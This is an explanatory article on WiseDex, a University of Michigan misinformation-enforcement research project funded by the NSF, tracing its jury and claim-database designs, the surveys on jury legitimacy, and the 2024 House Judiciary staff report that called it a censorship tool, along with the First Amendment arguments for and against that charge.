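# WiseDex, the University of Michigan misinformation project, and the House report that called it a censorship tool

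## The 2021 grant and the first design: juries to judge misinformation

WiseDex was a research project, led by the University of Michigan, to help social media companies apply their own rules against misinformation using paid online workers, juries of ordinary people and artificial intelligence. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funded it with a $750,000 grant. It is best known from a staff report released on 6 February 2024 by the House Judiciary Committee and its Select Subcommittee on the Weaponization of the Federal Government, which presented it as a leading example of federally funded, AI-powered censorship.

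### How platforms handled misinformation in 2021

Most large platforms had a policy against harmfully misleading posts. A post was misleading if it would lead readers to believe something false, and harmful if that belief could hurt them or somebody else. The policies also set out enforcement, which could mean attaching a warning label to a post, showing it to fewer people, or taking it down.

Before any of that, the platform has to find the post. *NSF Convergence Accelerator Track F*, the 2022 application for a second round of money from the Center for Social Media Responsibility, the university unit that ran the project, described how this worked. Users flagged some posts. A classifier, software trained to sort items into categories, picked out others that looked like misinformation in general. The platform's trust and safety team, which writes and applies the content rules, also searched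 for keywords on topics that worried them. Software then handled some posts automatically and sent the rest to human reviewers, who often worked for outside contractors such as Accenture and judged each post against a long codebook.

Platforms missed many offending posts. Users flag posts selectively, and sometimes strategically. Classifiers face a trade-off between recall, the share of all offending posts that they catch, and precision, the share of the posts they catch that are actually offending. The general-purpose classifiers of the time were so weak that a high-recall setting would have given reviewers too many false alarms, so platforms chose to miss more posts instead. Keyword searches could work well, but trust and safety teams ran them on only a few topics and rarely in languages other than English. In one sample of misinformation that the Michigan team cited, Facebook had failed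 to label 29 percent of the English items, 68 percent of the Italian and 70 percent of the Spanish.

Reviewers also disagreed with one another. They forgot guidance that was in the codebook, and there might be no specific guidance for new or rarely shared claims. In that case, the reviewer had to fall back on the general policy and decide, in effect, whether the claim was false and how much damage it might do.

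Better search tools would not settle who should make that decision. *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators* (Martel, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) reviews the candidates, all of which have critics. Some people accuse the companies of doing too little about falsehoods, while others, mostly on the right, accuse them of political censorship. Professional fact-checkers are too few to keep pace, and Republicans in particular distrust them. Crowds of ordinary users sound more democratic, but warning labels from crowds are less effective than those from fact-checkers, and labels attributed to AI are less effective still. A government agency that ruled on the truth of political claims would often be ruling on claims about itself, and in the United States the First Amendment is also an obstacle.

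Specialists have not agreed on a definition either. An article carried by the Pulitzer Center cites a 2023 survey of 150 misinformation experts, who often disagreed about which kinds of content count. It also describes a National Academies committee that began with a working definition of scientific misinformation as information that counters the scientific consensus. The committee's chair, Kasisomayajula Viswanath, acknowledged that this definition did not settle when a consensus exists or when dissent from it is legitimate. *Contesting Authority to Adjudicate Misinformation* (2025) treats the past decade's disputes over misinformation as a struggle over who has the authority to decide what counts as misinformation.

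### Track F and the Michigan award

The NSF entered this field through its Convergence Accelerator, a programme that pays teams to turn research into something usable on a short timetable. Teams also take a course in interviewing prospective users, building early prototypes and pitching. In 2021 the programme opened Track F, "Trust and Authenticity in Communication Systems". Its stated goal was to develop prototype tools, techniques and teaching materials "to support increased citizen trust in public information of all sorts", by preventing, mitigating and adapting to threats to communication systems. Twelve teams received Phase I grants of up to $750,000 each for the first year. Six went on to Phase II, with grants of up to $5 million each.

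The projects varied. *NSF grants nearly $7.5 million to universities developing anti-'misinformation' tools*, an article in the conservative higher education outlet Campus Reform, describes a University of Wisconsin–Madison plan to test corrections to false claims about vaccines and elections, and a digital literacy platform at Buffalo for schoolchildren and older people. An NSF spokesperson told the outlet that the agency "does not partner directly" with platforms such as Twitter and Facebook on this work, though the universities that win the grants may do so.

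Michigan's grant, award number 2137469, was titled "Misinformation Judgments with Public Legitimacy" and provided $750,000 for the year from 1 October 2021 to 30 September 2022. Paul Resnick, a professor of information who directs the Center for Social Media Responsibility, was principal investigator. Amy Zhang, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, was a co-principal investigator. The center's *CSMR awarded NSF Convergence Accelerator grant* also lists David Jurgens of Michigan as a co-principal investigator. The team included two researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), David Rand, who studies why people believe and share false news, and the political scientist Adam Berinsky. It also included Benji Loney of TrustLab, a start-up that sells trust and safety services to platforms, who had run trust and safety teams himself.

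Resnick had worked on related problems for decades. His curriculum vitae (Resnick, 2024) lists an award for GroupLens, an early system that used people's ratings to recommend things to others, and a 1996 article with James Miller on labelling web pages, "PICS: Internet Access Controls Without Censorship".

### Juries, golden sets and forecasts

The first design started from the view that decisions about misinformation are partly subjective. The University of Michigan School of Information's *Center for Social Media Responsibility awarded NSF Convergence Accelerator grant* (2021) describes the aim as making these decisions in a way that people would accept as legitimate, whatever their politics. A body is legitimate in this sense if people accept that it is entitled to decide, even when they think it has decided wrongly.

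Resnick told Campus Reform that a major early task was to establish the juries' "conditions of legitimacy", meaning who should sit on a jury, what content the jurors should see and how they should review it. A jury would then receive a post with fact-checks and other relevant information, deliberate, and judge whether the post was misleading enough to deserve some enforcement.

Each month, the posts that juries had judged would form a "golden set", a reference standard for platforms. A company could run its own classifier or reviewers on the same posts and see how often they agreed with the jury. Because a monthly set would cover only a small fraction of what people publish, the team also planned a forecasting service, software that would predict how a jury would judge any post after looking at the evidence. The software would estimate the jury's conclusion rather than whether the post is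 true, so if juries tend to err in some direction, an accurate forecast will err the same way.

The platform would then decide whether to label a post, limit its spread, remove it or leave it alone. How much discretion this left the company is debatable, since Resnick also spoke of platforms "deferring to publicly legitimate judgments". The most natural reading is that the jury would decide whether a post was misleading enough to act on, and the company would choose the action.

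The design appealed to the companies because it offered them protection from criticism. The team reasoned that if the public accepted the answer key, platforms would be free to experiment with ways of detecting misinformation. It made this argument more bluntly in an October 2021 pitch to the NSF that the House investigators later quoted. The team built an initial version of the forecasting service before changing the design in 2022.

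### Could ordinary people judge well?

All of this assumes that lay people can make the judgments competently, and that partisans among them will not simply vote for their side. Resnick tested both points with Aljohara Alfayez, Jane Im and Eric Gilbert in a study published in the journal *Collective Intelligence*, which the University of Michigan School of Information's *Reviewing evidence improves crowdworkers' misinformation judgments, reduces partisan bias* (2023) summarises. They recruited liberal and conservative crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, to judge 374 news articles under three conditions:

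- With no research, workers read the article and gave a verdict.
- With individual research, they also searched the web for corroborating evidence and supplied a link to the best they found.
- With collective research, they did no searching and instead reviewed links that workers in the individual condition had found.

Both kinds of research reduced the disagreement between liberals and conservatives. Individual research brought the crowdworkers' verdicts closest to those of journalists, and with it a panel of 16 or more crowdworkers did better than a panel of three journalists. Resnick concluded that crowd judgments could stand in for the truth where a panel of journalists was too expensive or impossible to assemble, "but only if you ask the crowdworkers to do some searching."

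This is encouraging for the jury idea, with two reservations. The workers were judged by their agreement with journalists, so the result will not persuade anyone who thinks journalists are biased. The workers also reached their verdicts independently, whereas the Michigan juries were supposed to deliberate. Martel and colleagues describe the evidence on deliberation as mixed, because talking sometimes improves a group's judgment and sometimes gives its weaker members too much influence.

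### Would the public accept them?

There was already some reason to doubt that people would accept even a competent jury. *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, 2022), which Zhang co-wrote, compared how 100 Facebook users viewed four ways of moderating the platform: paid contractors, algorithms, expert panels and "digital juries" of users. Participants found expert panels the most legitimate. According to a policy brief on the work from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), they thought algorithms the most impartial of the four but still less legitimate than the experts.

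During Phase I the Michigan team ran two online surveys, with 676 and 660 people matched to the US population on age, gender, ethnicity and region. Participants rated hypothetical juries and chose between pairs of them. When jurors did not talk to each other, lay juries with no qualifications scored below expert juries. The gap closed when the team specified that the lay jurors had some minimum knowledge and could talk to each other. Republicans and Democrats mostly ranked the options alike, though Republicans trusted every kind of jury less. Republicans also clearly preferred juries that included members of both parties, while Democrats thought these no better than juries picked at random.

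Berinsky, Rand, Zhang and Resnick then joined Cameron Martel of MIT in a much larger version of the study, which appeared in the journal *PNAS Nexus* in May 2025. They fixed their analysis plan in advance and surveyed 3,000 Americans through the polling firm YouGov between 17 July and 23 August 2023. Each participant assessed 20 juries that would decide whether to label content on a platform such as Facebook "harmfully misleading". The researchers told participants to suppose that they disagreed with each jury's decision, because that is when legitimacy matters. Participants answered five questions about each jury, such as whether it could be trusted and whether it should be the authority, on a scale from 1 to 7 with 4 as neutral.

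Expert juries always had three members. Lay juries had 3, 30 or 3,000 members, who either had or had not taken a test of news knowledge and reasoning. The researchers also varied whether jurors discussed the content. The table gives average ratings derived from Martel and colleagues' figures. The first six rows cover three-person juries that had no discussion, and the lay jurors in those rows had not taken the test.

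| Who decides | Average legitimacy (1–7) |
|---|---|
| Domain experts, such as health professionals for medical claims | 4.17 |
| Professional fact-checkers | 4.14 |
| Professional journalists | 3.72 |
| Politically balanced lay jury | 3.61 |
| Nationally representative lay jury | 3.45 |
| Randomly chosen users of the platform | 3.15 |
| Computer algorithm | 2.97 |
| Head of the social media company | 2.79 |
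| Coin flip | 2.78 |

The head of the company, in other words, did about as well as the coin.

Participants rated lay juries of 30 higher than juries of 3, but expanding them to 3,000 added nothing. The knowledge test and discussion also raised ratings. A nationally representative jury with 30 members, a test and discussion was rated 4.21, and its politically balanced counterpart 4.15, both level with the domain experts in the table. This comparison slightly favors the lay juries because those experts were not allowed to confer. Domain experts who did confer were rated about 4.33. When participants had to choose between two juries, however, they picked the best lay juries about as often as the conferring experts, in 67 or 68 percent of pairings compared with 66 percent.

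In this survey, Republicans rated experts, especially fact-checkers, lower than Democrats did, but the two parties rated lay juries about equally. In the Phase I surveys, Republicans had been more distrustful across the board. Republicans rated the best lay juries above conferring experts, Democrats rated them below, and independents rated the two about the same. But Republicans, too, preferred domain experts and fact-checkers to small, untested lay juries.

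The ratings are modest in absolute terms, which is unsurprising because every participant had to imagine a decision they disagreed with. Participants never saw a real verdict on a post, and seeing one could raise or lower their ratings. Martel and colleagues asked only about juries that private companies might use, and they warn against applying the results to moderation by government.

The low rating of algorithms is a problem for the forecasting service, since under the first design software would have assessed nearly every post and a jury very few. Martel and colleagues suggest that algorithms trained on the decisions of well-regarded juries might gain some of the juries' standing. Their survey did not test this, because the option participants rated so low was just "computer algorithm", with no mention of a jury.

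## The 2022 redesign: a database of false claims, and the loss of funding

By the time YouGov ran the larger survey in 2023, the Michigan team had given up the golden sets and the forecasting service, after finding that platforms had little interest in them.

The team learned this by interviewing 19 prospective users as part of the Convergence Accelerator's course. Eleven were associated with technology platforms, four were journalists or fact-checkers, two were academics, one led an industry consortium and one led an advocacy group. In its Phase II proposal, the Center for Social Media Responsibility reported that many of them were intrigued by the idea of borrowing legitimacy from a representative jury. But people inside and outside the companies agreed that it was more urgent for platforms to deal with new misinformation and to catch more of the offending posts, especially those not in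 English. A platform could take weeks to organise enforcement against a new claim, and by then much of the harm had been done.

In the interviews, the Michigan team also learned that trust and safety teams had little capacity to build their own software or machine learning models, even inside huge companies. Benji Loney of TrustLab had found the same in his earlier work. But trust and safety teams could already search posts by keyword, so the Michigan team decided to give them better search terms.

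### The model: databases of image fingerprints

Several interviewees cited the database of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry consortium, as a precedent. The database contains "perceptual hashes" of images and videos made by terrorist groups. A perceptual hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a picture, and it changes little if someone resizes or recompresses the file. A platform can compute the hash of each new upload and check it against the shared list. The Internet Watch Foundation keeps a similar database for child sexual abuse material. The Michigan team began calling its project "GIFCT for misinfo" when talking with people in the industry.

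The WiseDex counterpart of a hash was the claim profile, a database entry for one false claim. Each profile would hold search terms in several languages, evidence about the claim, a jury's judgments and example posts. The team wanted claims that were "searchable", meaning that queries could find the vast majority of matching posts without too many irrelevant ones, and "recognizable", meaning that reviewers could quickly agree on whether a post contained the claim.

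Claims are much harder to match than images, as the team acknowledged. Copies of a photograph look alike, but two people can make the same claim in different words. *ArCOV19-Rumors* (2020), which collected Arabic tweets about COVID, encountered this problem with a rumour about Donald Trump and disinfectants. The fact-checkers' statement of the claim used one Arabic word for disinfectants and their example tweet used another, so the search had to include both.

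People can also use the same words to say opposite things, which is a worse problem. *Catching Zika Fever* (2017) describes three tweets that matched a query about vaccines and microcephaly, a birth defect. One blamed a Zika vaccine for the condition, one said there was no evidence for that, and the third took no position.

A database of child abuse images lists material that is illegal almost everywhere, whereas the WiseDex database would list claims that somebody had judged false and harmful. Such judgments can be mistaken or go out of date, so the project kept the jury to make and revise them.

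### Policy trees

The team drew each platform's policy as a separate tree, because platforms have different rules and a single list of banned claims would have suited none of them. One branch might start with harmful COVID misinformation. Twitter's published guidelines divided this into subtopics, including claims of a deliberate conspiracy by powerful forces, which Twitter removed, and claims that misrepresented how well vaccines protect people, which it labelled. These subtopics can be divided further, down to single claims, such as the claim that vaccines suppress the immune response.

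A branch is useful to a platform if the posts under it are about equally misleading and equally harmful, because the platform can then treat them alike. The team called this "policy homogeneity". If a branch was uniform with one exception, that exception could have its own enforcement action.

The team planned to merge the platforms' trees into one tree for each of four subjects: health, elections, climate change and conflict between groups. A working group of eight to ten people from platforms, universities and civil society would collect criteria from published guidelines, the Facebook Oversight Board, academics and advocacy groups. Platforms could add their private guidelines under a non-disclosure agreement. The working group would include every criterion it found, without deciding which ones a platform should use. Each platform would then remove the criteria irrelevant to its policy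 and attach its own enforcement actions to the rest.

A company with no rule against climate misinformation could therefore ignore that whole branch. This was a real but incomplete safeguard against one body setting the rules for everyone, since companies might well have taken ideas for new rules from a ready-made menu that included advocacy groups' criteria.

### One claim through the four stages

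The team's running example was the claim that COVID vaccines suppress people's immune response. Under the plan, the claim would have reached the database as follows.

**Collecting material.** The raw material would be published fact-checks and posts. Software from Meedan, a non-profit that supports fact-checking organisations, already gathered fact-checks from more than 40 sources. Reviewers and fact-checkers' tip lines would supply some of the posts, and paid crowd workers would search Twitter and YouTube for others. A crowd worker would have to find a query for which at least two of the first ten results deserved a new profile. The bar was low at this stage. A post qualified if it matched no existing profile and the worker thought that "some people might consider it" harmful misinformation. In the example, this stage produces a Reuters fact-check and posts saying that the vaccines have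 "negative efficacy".

A more experienced worker, helped by software that groups similar posts, notices the connection and writes down the claim that vaccines suppress the immune response. The worker then looks for posts that make the claim but would not break the same rules. If there are any, the wording is too broad and the worker narrows it.

To judge the claim, an expert assembles a casebook of arguments for and against its being misleading or harmful, with links to evidence. The expert may cite trustworthy published sources but may not interview people or do original research. An epidemiologist who tried this task for the team offered two arguments. The first was that vaccines do not suppress the immune system the way chemotherapy does, with a link to the Reuters fact-check. The second was that the immune response improves for at least several months after vaccination, with a link to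 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

The casebook then goes to a lay jury chosen to represent important viewpoints, which for a polarised American topic means both Republicans and Democrats. Before reading it, each juror estimates how likely the claim is to be true, because platforms may not care about falsehoods that nobody would believe. The jurors then discuss the evidence and vote yes or no on most criteria. They rate harm as a range on a scale from 1 to 100 by comparing the claim with others. They can send the casebook back if they find it incomplete or biased.

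Casebooks would be public, and people could appeal on three grounds: that the casebook left out relevant arguments or evidence, that new evidence contradicted it, or that some posts matched the claim without breaking the rule. A small panel would screen out frivolous appeals. For the others, an expert would consider amending the casebook and a new jury would reassess the claim.

To make each claim searchable, crowd workers and software would propose search terms and test them on public posts. The project's promotional video gives the examples "negative efficacy" in English and "eficacia negativa" in Spanish. The Foundation for Freedom Online, a group hostile to the NSF programme, has transcribed the video. Reviewers would label the posts the searches found. The posts they disagreed about most would go to another jury, which would decide whether each one matched the claim and explain its decision.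 These explained examples would help train other reviewers.

In the first design a jury judged one post at a time, but in the new design a single verdict on a claim could affect thousands of posts on every platform that used the profile. That would make enforcement more consistent, but it would also spread any mistake more widely.

### What a 10 percent floor means

A search term could be included in a profile if at least 10 percent of the posts it returned matched the claim, so reviewers might have to discard as many as 90 percent of the results. The team set this low threshold because it was more concerned about missing relevant posts than about giving reviewers extra work. Each profile would include an estimate of every search term's precision, so a busy platform could run only the more precise ones.

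Low precision is normal in this kind of search. *ArCOV19-Rumors* used queries refined by hand for each claim, and more than half of the tweets they retrieved were still irrelevant. It counted tweets as relevant whether they asserted the claim, denied it or joked about it, so a platform looking only for assertions of the claim would have found even fewer matches.

Keyword search therefore needed human review. At the 10 percent minimum, a platform that automatically labelled every result would be wrong about nine out of ten.

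### The planned software

The team planned two programs to improve on plain searching. One, the claim matcher, would take the text of a post and return the claims it most resembled, each with a confidence score. It was meant to have higher precision and recall than keywords, and to process each post once instead of running many searches over it. TrustLab already sold a similar service, but it matched posts to published fact-checks because the claim profiles did not yet exist.

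The problem was hard, and researchers were still holding contests on it three years later. *SemEval-2025 Task 7* (2025) asked entrants to match social media posts to earlier fact-checks across languages. Its organisers noted that previous work had left out entire major language families.

The reviewer assistant would show the people who judge posts a short list of claims that a post might contain. They would decide whether the post made any of those claims, without having to remember which of many rules might apply. In the simplest version, the reviewer would paste the post's text into a separate browser tab. More elaborate versions would highlight likely misinformation in the reviewer's queue, or fill in the platform's own form once the reviewer had picked a claim.

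The table shows how the plan divided the work.

| Step | What people decide | What software does |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting material | Whether a post deserves a new profile | Gathers fact-checks and suggests search words |
| Wording the claim | What the claim is | Groups similar posts |
| Judging the claim | An expert selects the evidence and a lay jury gives the verdict | Supporting tools only |
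| Preparing searches | Which sample posts match the claim | Proposes search terms and estimates their precision |
| Finding posts | The platform chooses the claims and thresholds | Runs the searches or the claim matcher |
| Judging a post | The platform's reviewer decides whether it matches | Suggests possible claims |
| Enforcement | The platform sets the action for each branch of its tree | Outside WiseDex, in the platform's own systems |

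The process required people to decide what counted as a false claim. People were also meant to decide whether a post contained one, and the team described its tools as ways to "surface content for human review". But nothing in the proposal would have obliged a platform to use them that way. If the claim matcher gave a post a high confidence score, a company could have acted on the post at once without human review, as platforms already did with some posts.

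### What the team built and tested

Most of this existed only on paper. The team ran two pilots during Phase I, both of single steps in the process.

In the first pilot, the team hired six epidemiologists through the freelancing site UpWork to assemble casebooks. All of them understood the task, and they took an average of 49 minutes each. They generally rated one another's work favourably, though they sometimes asked for more arguments or evidence "to avoid an appearance of bias." The team concluded that a casebook should sometimes include an argument with no trustworthy evidence behind it, along with a note that the evidence was poor. This seems right, because a juror who suspects that the other side has been left out is unlikely to trust the result, and both arguments in the team's sample profile counted against the claim about immune response.

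For the second pilot, crowd workers on the research site Prolific wrote search queries for six claims in ten languages, including English, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi and Tagalog, and produced usable queries in every language. Other workers checked the tweets that some of these queries retrieved and found that between 15 and 60 percent were "directly related to the claims", above the 10 percent floor. But a tweet that debunks a claim is also directly related to it, so the share that spread the claim may have been lower. The team also did not report recall, although missed posts were the problem the platforms most wanted solved.

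The reviewer assistant got as far as mock-ups, which the team showed to platforms and to the contractors that supply reviewers. Six potential customers, including two very large platforms, said they were interested in trying the tool on live work, several of them only if they did not have to change their existing software. There is no sign that any of the six held a trial, or that any platform ever used WiseDex. The closest documented connection with platforms is the project's Phase I advisory board, which included employees of Twitter, Google and TikTok. They gave advice and had no responsibility for the work.

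Some public descriptions made the project sound further along than it was. Derouin (2022) wrote that the tool "is being launched" in *Web-based tool WiseDex combats the spread of misinformation online*, a university press notice published on 26 July 2022, just before the team was to present the tool at an NSF exhibition. The Foundation for Freedom Online reproduced a picture of a dashboard that rated a post 80 percent likely to match the claim about vaccines. It treated the dashboard as a working product, but the picture was most likely one of the mock-ups.

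The team planned to build the database in Phase II. It aimed to have at least 400 claim profiles in English and Spanish by the end of the first year and to add 1,000 in the second. At the pilot's pace, the casebooks for all 1,400 would have taken experts about 1,140 hours, or some seven months of full-time work for one person. That is feasible if other subjects are no harder than epidemiology. Nobody had measured the cost of the juries, because the team had not yet given a casebook to one.

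### Outside partners and public report cards

Two of the planned sources of claims later became controversial. The first was the Election Integrity Partnership, a research coalition based at Stanford and the University of Washington that tracked misleading claims about US elections. It had agreed to supply a feed of misleading content about the 2022 elections, and Kate Starbird of the University of Washington had written a letter of collaboration.

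The second was government. In the project's public summary, WiseDex welcomed "inquiries from government agencies and other organizations that surface claims" suitable for the database. An agency could thus have proposed a particular claim for WiseDex to profile. The plan still required an expert and a jury to assess any claim before it entered the database, and the platform would still choose whether to act on it. But the invitation did not limit which agencies could take part or what they could propose, so an agency could have submitted claims about its own conduct. No agency appears to have taken up the invitation. The full proposal lists none among its sources of claims, and there is no record of one sending any.

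The team also planned to put some public pressure on the platforms. It would collect new posts from sites where most posts are public, such as Twitter, YouTube and Reddit, label those that matched a claim profile, and check later what the platform had done about them. Because the posts were public, the team could do this even if a platform declined to use WiseDex. Report cards would then show, for each language, what fraction of the posts that should have had a warning label under the platform's own policy got one within an hour, a day or three days. The team hoped that advocacy groups and policy makers would use the results.

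The team recognised the danger of enforcing too much. It planned a YouGov survey to find out how many wrongly flagged posts the public would tolerate in exchange for catching more misinformation, and it argued that better matching would reduce the false positives "that threaten free speech". The report cards, as the team outlined them, would have measured how much misinformation a platform missed or was slow to act on, but not the posts it labelled or removed by mistake.

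### The end of the project

The NSF turned down the Phase II proposal. The team announced on the WiseDex website that its application was "sadly, not funded", without giving a reason. The Federalist's *After Trump’s Election, Several NSF-Funded Censorship Tools Go Missing* (2025) names five projects that received the further $5 million. One was Co-Insights, led by Meedan, which would have been a partner in WiseDex. All five made tools for journalists, researchers, fact-checkers or community groups, whereas WiseDex was meant for the platforms' own enforcement teams. There is no direct evidence that the NSF was wary of enforcement, although this difference might suggest it.

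After the Phase I grant ran out, the team continued its jury research, which led to the study by Martel and colleagues, and its work on generating search terms in several languages. It also kept looking for clients, partners and funders. According to the project's website, now an archive, WiseDex ended in 2023. Resnick told The Federalist in 2025 that it "is not currently active."

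## The February 2024 House report and its case against WiseDex

WiseDex had already ended when Congress took an interest in it. Republican staff wrote the interim report of 6 February 2024, "The Weaponization of the National Science Foundation", for Jim Jordan of Ohio, who chaired both the House Judiciary Committee and the Select Subcommittee. They drew on non-public documents, including NSF emails and slides that grantees had presented to the agency. Within hours of the report's release, Jordan subpoenaed the NSF, complaining that it "has not produced the highest priority documents", according to the Washington Examiner's *House weaponization panel subpoenas National Science Foundation over misinformation research* (2024).

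The staff criticised four projects by name: WiseDex, Co-Insights, Course Correct and Search Lit. They also accused the NSF of coaching its grantees on how to handle the press. The passage on WiseDex is short, but Jordan quoted its main piece of evidence in his opening statement at a hearing the same morning.

### Censorship without the labour

The staff argued that anyone who wanted to suppress speech online used to need people to read it first. In the episodes the Select Subcommittee had investigated earlier, White House officials complained to companies about posts they disliked, and the Election Integrity Partnership sent platforms thousands of links. Even a large team can read only so many posts in a day, but AI can go through all of them. In the staff's view, AI therefore removes the main practical limit on censorship, and the NSF was spending taxpayers' money to develop it.

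Republican members took this further at the hearing, according to the transcript in the House Judiciary Committee's *Hearing on the Weaponization of the Federal Government* (2024). Kelly Armstrong of North Dakota predicted that software would eventually prevent people from posting on certain topics, rather than remove their posts afterwards. Thomas Massie of Kentucky imagined "one bureaucrat who is censoring millions of people at once". Matt Gaetz of Florida described a chain in which the government pays universities, the universities build tools and the technology companies use them, which distances the companies from the censorship.

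Much of this is a fair account of what WiseDex was for. The forecasting service would have scored any post, and in the second design a single jury verdict could have affected thousands of posts. The team wanted more enforcement, and most of the posts it had in mind were lawful, since being wrong about vaccines is not a crime in the United States.

But platforms had been using software to find and handle posts for years before WiseDex. The project would have improved a partly automated process that missed a lot, which is a smaller change than the one the staff described. Both designs left the decisions to experts, lay juries and private companies, and neither gave a vote to the bureaucrat Massie mentioned or to any other official. People who distrust experts or technology companies could still find plenty to dislike in that arrangement.

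### The October 2021 pitch

The staff's most damaging evidence was the speaker's notes for the team's first pitch. James Park, whom the Center for Social Media Responsibility lists as project manager, emailed the slides to the NSF in October 2021. The notes describe a service for policy makers at platforms who want to "push responsibility for difficult judgments to someone outside the company". The service would help them "by externalizing the difficult responsibility of censorship".

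Jordan told the hearing that the team wrote this "to get taxpayer money", but the NSF had already made the award in September. Pitching was part of the Convergence Accelerator's course, so the Michigan researchers were most likely practising in front of an agency that was already funding them. NewsBusters (2024), a conservative media-criticism site, made the same mistake when it called the slides a grant proposal. The NSF cannot have picked the project because of this sentence, but it received the sentence in the first weeks of the grant and continued to fund the project.

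The staff printed the quotation with two ellipses, and Jordan read it aloud as if it were continuous. Kat Cammack of Florida read out more of the slides later in the hearing. According to NewsBusters, the slides also included promises that platforms would "get good PR for their actions on misinformation" and could "do things that we know work without backlash". They contained the line "get people off our backs for how we act on misinformation" and an offer to "eliminate the need to defend specific procedures".

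Some of these lines probably fill the gaps, since they fit the broken sentence grammatically. If so, the staff cut nothing that would have helped the team, because the extra lines make the service sound even more like public relations for the platforms.

They do help show whose point of view the notes express. "Our backs" must mean the backs of platform managers, because the public was not complaining about how a group of Michigan professors acted on misinformation. The notes read like a common start-up exercise in which a team completes the sentence "our service helps these customers, who want this, by doing that". If so, much of what Cammack quoted lists wishes that the researchers attributed to their customers.

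The phrase about censorship, by contrast, comes after the "by", where the team describes what its own service would do, and nothing in the surrounding lines suggests that the team was using someone else's word.

The researchers may have used "censorship" loosely, for the moderation that platforms were already doing. In public, the University of Michigan School of Information had described the problem more politely, saying there was "little agreement on what process should be used" to decide which posts "should receive enforcement". Both words cover the same acts, but "enforcement" implies that they are justified, while "censorship" usually implies that they are not. The staff could fairly point out that the team had used the harsher word itself. Greg Steube of Florida found it worse that the researchers regarded censorship as a responsibility, and the sentence does treat it as a job somebody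 has to do.

"Externalizing" may be the more revealing word. The team's documents accurately leave the final action to the platform, but a company cannot easily hand over the blame for a decision without also giving up part of the decision. This objection applies less to the second design, which had a separate policy tree for each platform.

### Two designs run together

The staff explained the technology using the abstract of the 2021 award, which describes the first design. In NewsBusters' version of their account, a "golden set service" would determine what counts as misinformation, and software would tell a platform "for any content item" how true it was. The software would have covered any content item, but it would have predicted what a jury would conclude about the item rather than directly judging its truth. A platform in a hurry might well have treated that prediction as a truth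 score.

The staff then quoted emails that the team sent to platforms in July 2022. By then the team had dropped both the golden sets and the forecasts, and was promoting its planned database of claim profiles. The emails closely match the summary of the Phase II proposal, in which WiseDex combines "the wisdom of crowds and AI techniques" to flag more posts, and promises "more comprehensive, equitable, and consistent enforcement". The staff did not mention that the design had changed, so their readers would naturally conclude that the team was offering platforms software that could rate any post for truth.

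Much of the staff's complaint would still have applied if they had described the second design, because a company could have acted on the claim matcher's scores without human review. But the matcher would only have compared posts with claims that a jury had considered. The forecasting service, which the team had already abandoned, could have scored posts on subjects that no jury had ever looked at, so it was clearly the worse idea for anyone worried about machines judging the truth.

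The staff also quoted the team's language about scaling up enforcement, and the project's documents support them on this point. The full title of the Phase II proposal was "WiseDex: Enabling Fast, Comprehensive Misinformation Enforcement". But the mildest form of enforcement, the warning label, leaves the post in place and adds a comment, and calling that censorship stretches the word. The word fits better when a platform hides a post so thoroughly that almost nobody sees it.

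### The money and the missing refusal

The staff described the NSF as issuing "multi-million-dollar grants" and presented WiseDex as an example. WiseDex received $750,000, just under 2 percent of the $39 million that NewsBusters, citing the report, gave as the programme's cost.

WiseDex applied for a multi-million-dollar grant, and the NSF rejected the application. The staff's passage on the project leaves this out. Its nine footnotes, numbers 58 to 66, never cite the Phase II proposal, which is the fullest account of what the team wanted to build.

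The passage doesn't mention that the NSF declined to pay for building WiseDex, or that the project was over. This omission is more serious than the loose description of the money. The staff's thesis was that the NSF was financing a system of automated censorship, and WiseDex was their clearest case of a tool made for the people at platforms who label and remove posts.

The refusal only partly clears the NSF, because the agency knew from the start that the project was meant to guide enforcement and still paid for the first year.

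### Would funding such a tool violate the First Amendment?

The most serious charge against the project is that the statements in the pitch "plainly violate the First Amendment". Taken literally, this is wrong, because a sales pitch does not abridge anyone's speech. The Amendment forbids Congress to make any law "abridging the freedom of speech", and courts apply the same rule to federal agencies and the states.

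The Amendment also does not bind private companies, so a platform may delete a lawful post simply because its owners dislike it. The Amendment does bind the University of Michigan, a public institution, and in 1989 a federal court struck down the university's policy on offensive speech by students. But researchers who advise a company are not punishing anyone. The serious question is whether the NSF, by paying for a tool like WiseDex, would share responsibility for what a platform did with it.

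The best argument that government support for private censorship would be unconstitutional comes from *Norwood v. Harrison* (1973), in which the Supreme Court stopped Mississippi from lending textbooks to students at racially segregated private schools. Although the state had not told the schools to discriminate, the Court objected to the help itself because a state may not "induce, encourage or promote" private conduct that would be unconstitutional for the state itself. Lee Fang, an independent journalist who testified at the hearing, seems to have had this principle in mind when he called it "axiomatic" that the government cannot censor by proxy.

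Applied to WiseDex, the argument is that the NSF could not have ordered Twitter to label lawful posts about vaccines, so it could not pay a university to help Twitter label more of them. WiseDex's *Public Executive Summary* also invited government agencies to suggest claims for the database. By Jordan's account, the White House was pressing platforms to remove posts. On this argument, a tool that made removal cheaper and gave the company someone else to blame would have made it easier for the company to give in to that pressure.

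When the government restricts speech because of its content, it normally has to pass "strict scrutiny" in court, which means showing a compelling reason and using the least restrictive means available. Armstrong argued that paying outsiders to do the work lets officials avoid that test. Darrell Issa of California phrased the conclusion as an amendment under which "the NSF shall award no grant that abridges speech".

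The opposing argument is that paying for something is different from controlling it. In *Rendell-Baker v. Kohn* (1982), a private school that got at least 90 percent of its budget from public funds had dismissed several teachers, some of whom said it was punishing them for their speech. The Supreme Court held that the dismissals were the school's own acts. In *Blum v. Yaretsky*, decided the same day, it held that the government is normally responsible for a private decision only if it coerced the decision or encouraged it so strongly that the choice was really the government's.

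The NSF did not write any platform's rules or choose the claims, and the agency would not have penalized a company that ignored WiseDex. Norman Eisen, a former ambassador and the Democrats' witness at the House Judiciary Committee hearing, said that the First Amendment allows the government "to support scientific or scholarly research on AI". He compared AI to trains, which had carried his mother to Auschwitz and helped his father escape from Warsaw. The comparison suits a general technology better than a product meant to help platforms enforce rules about speech, but his legal point does not depend on it.

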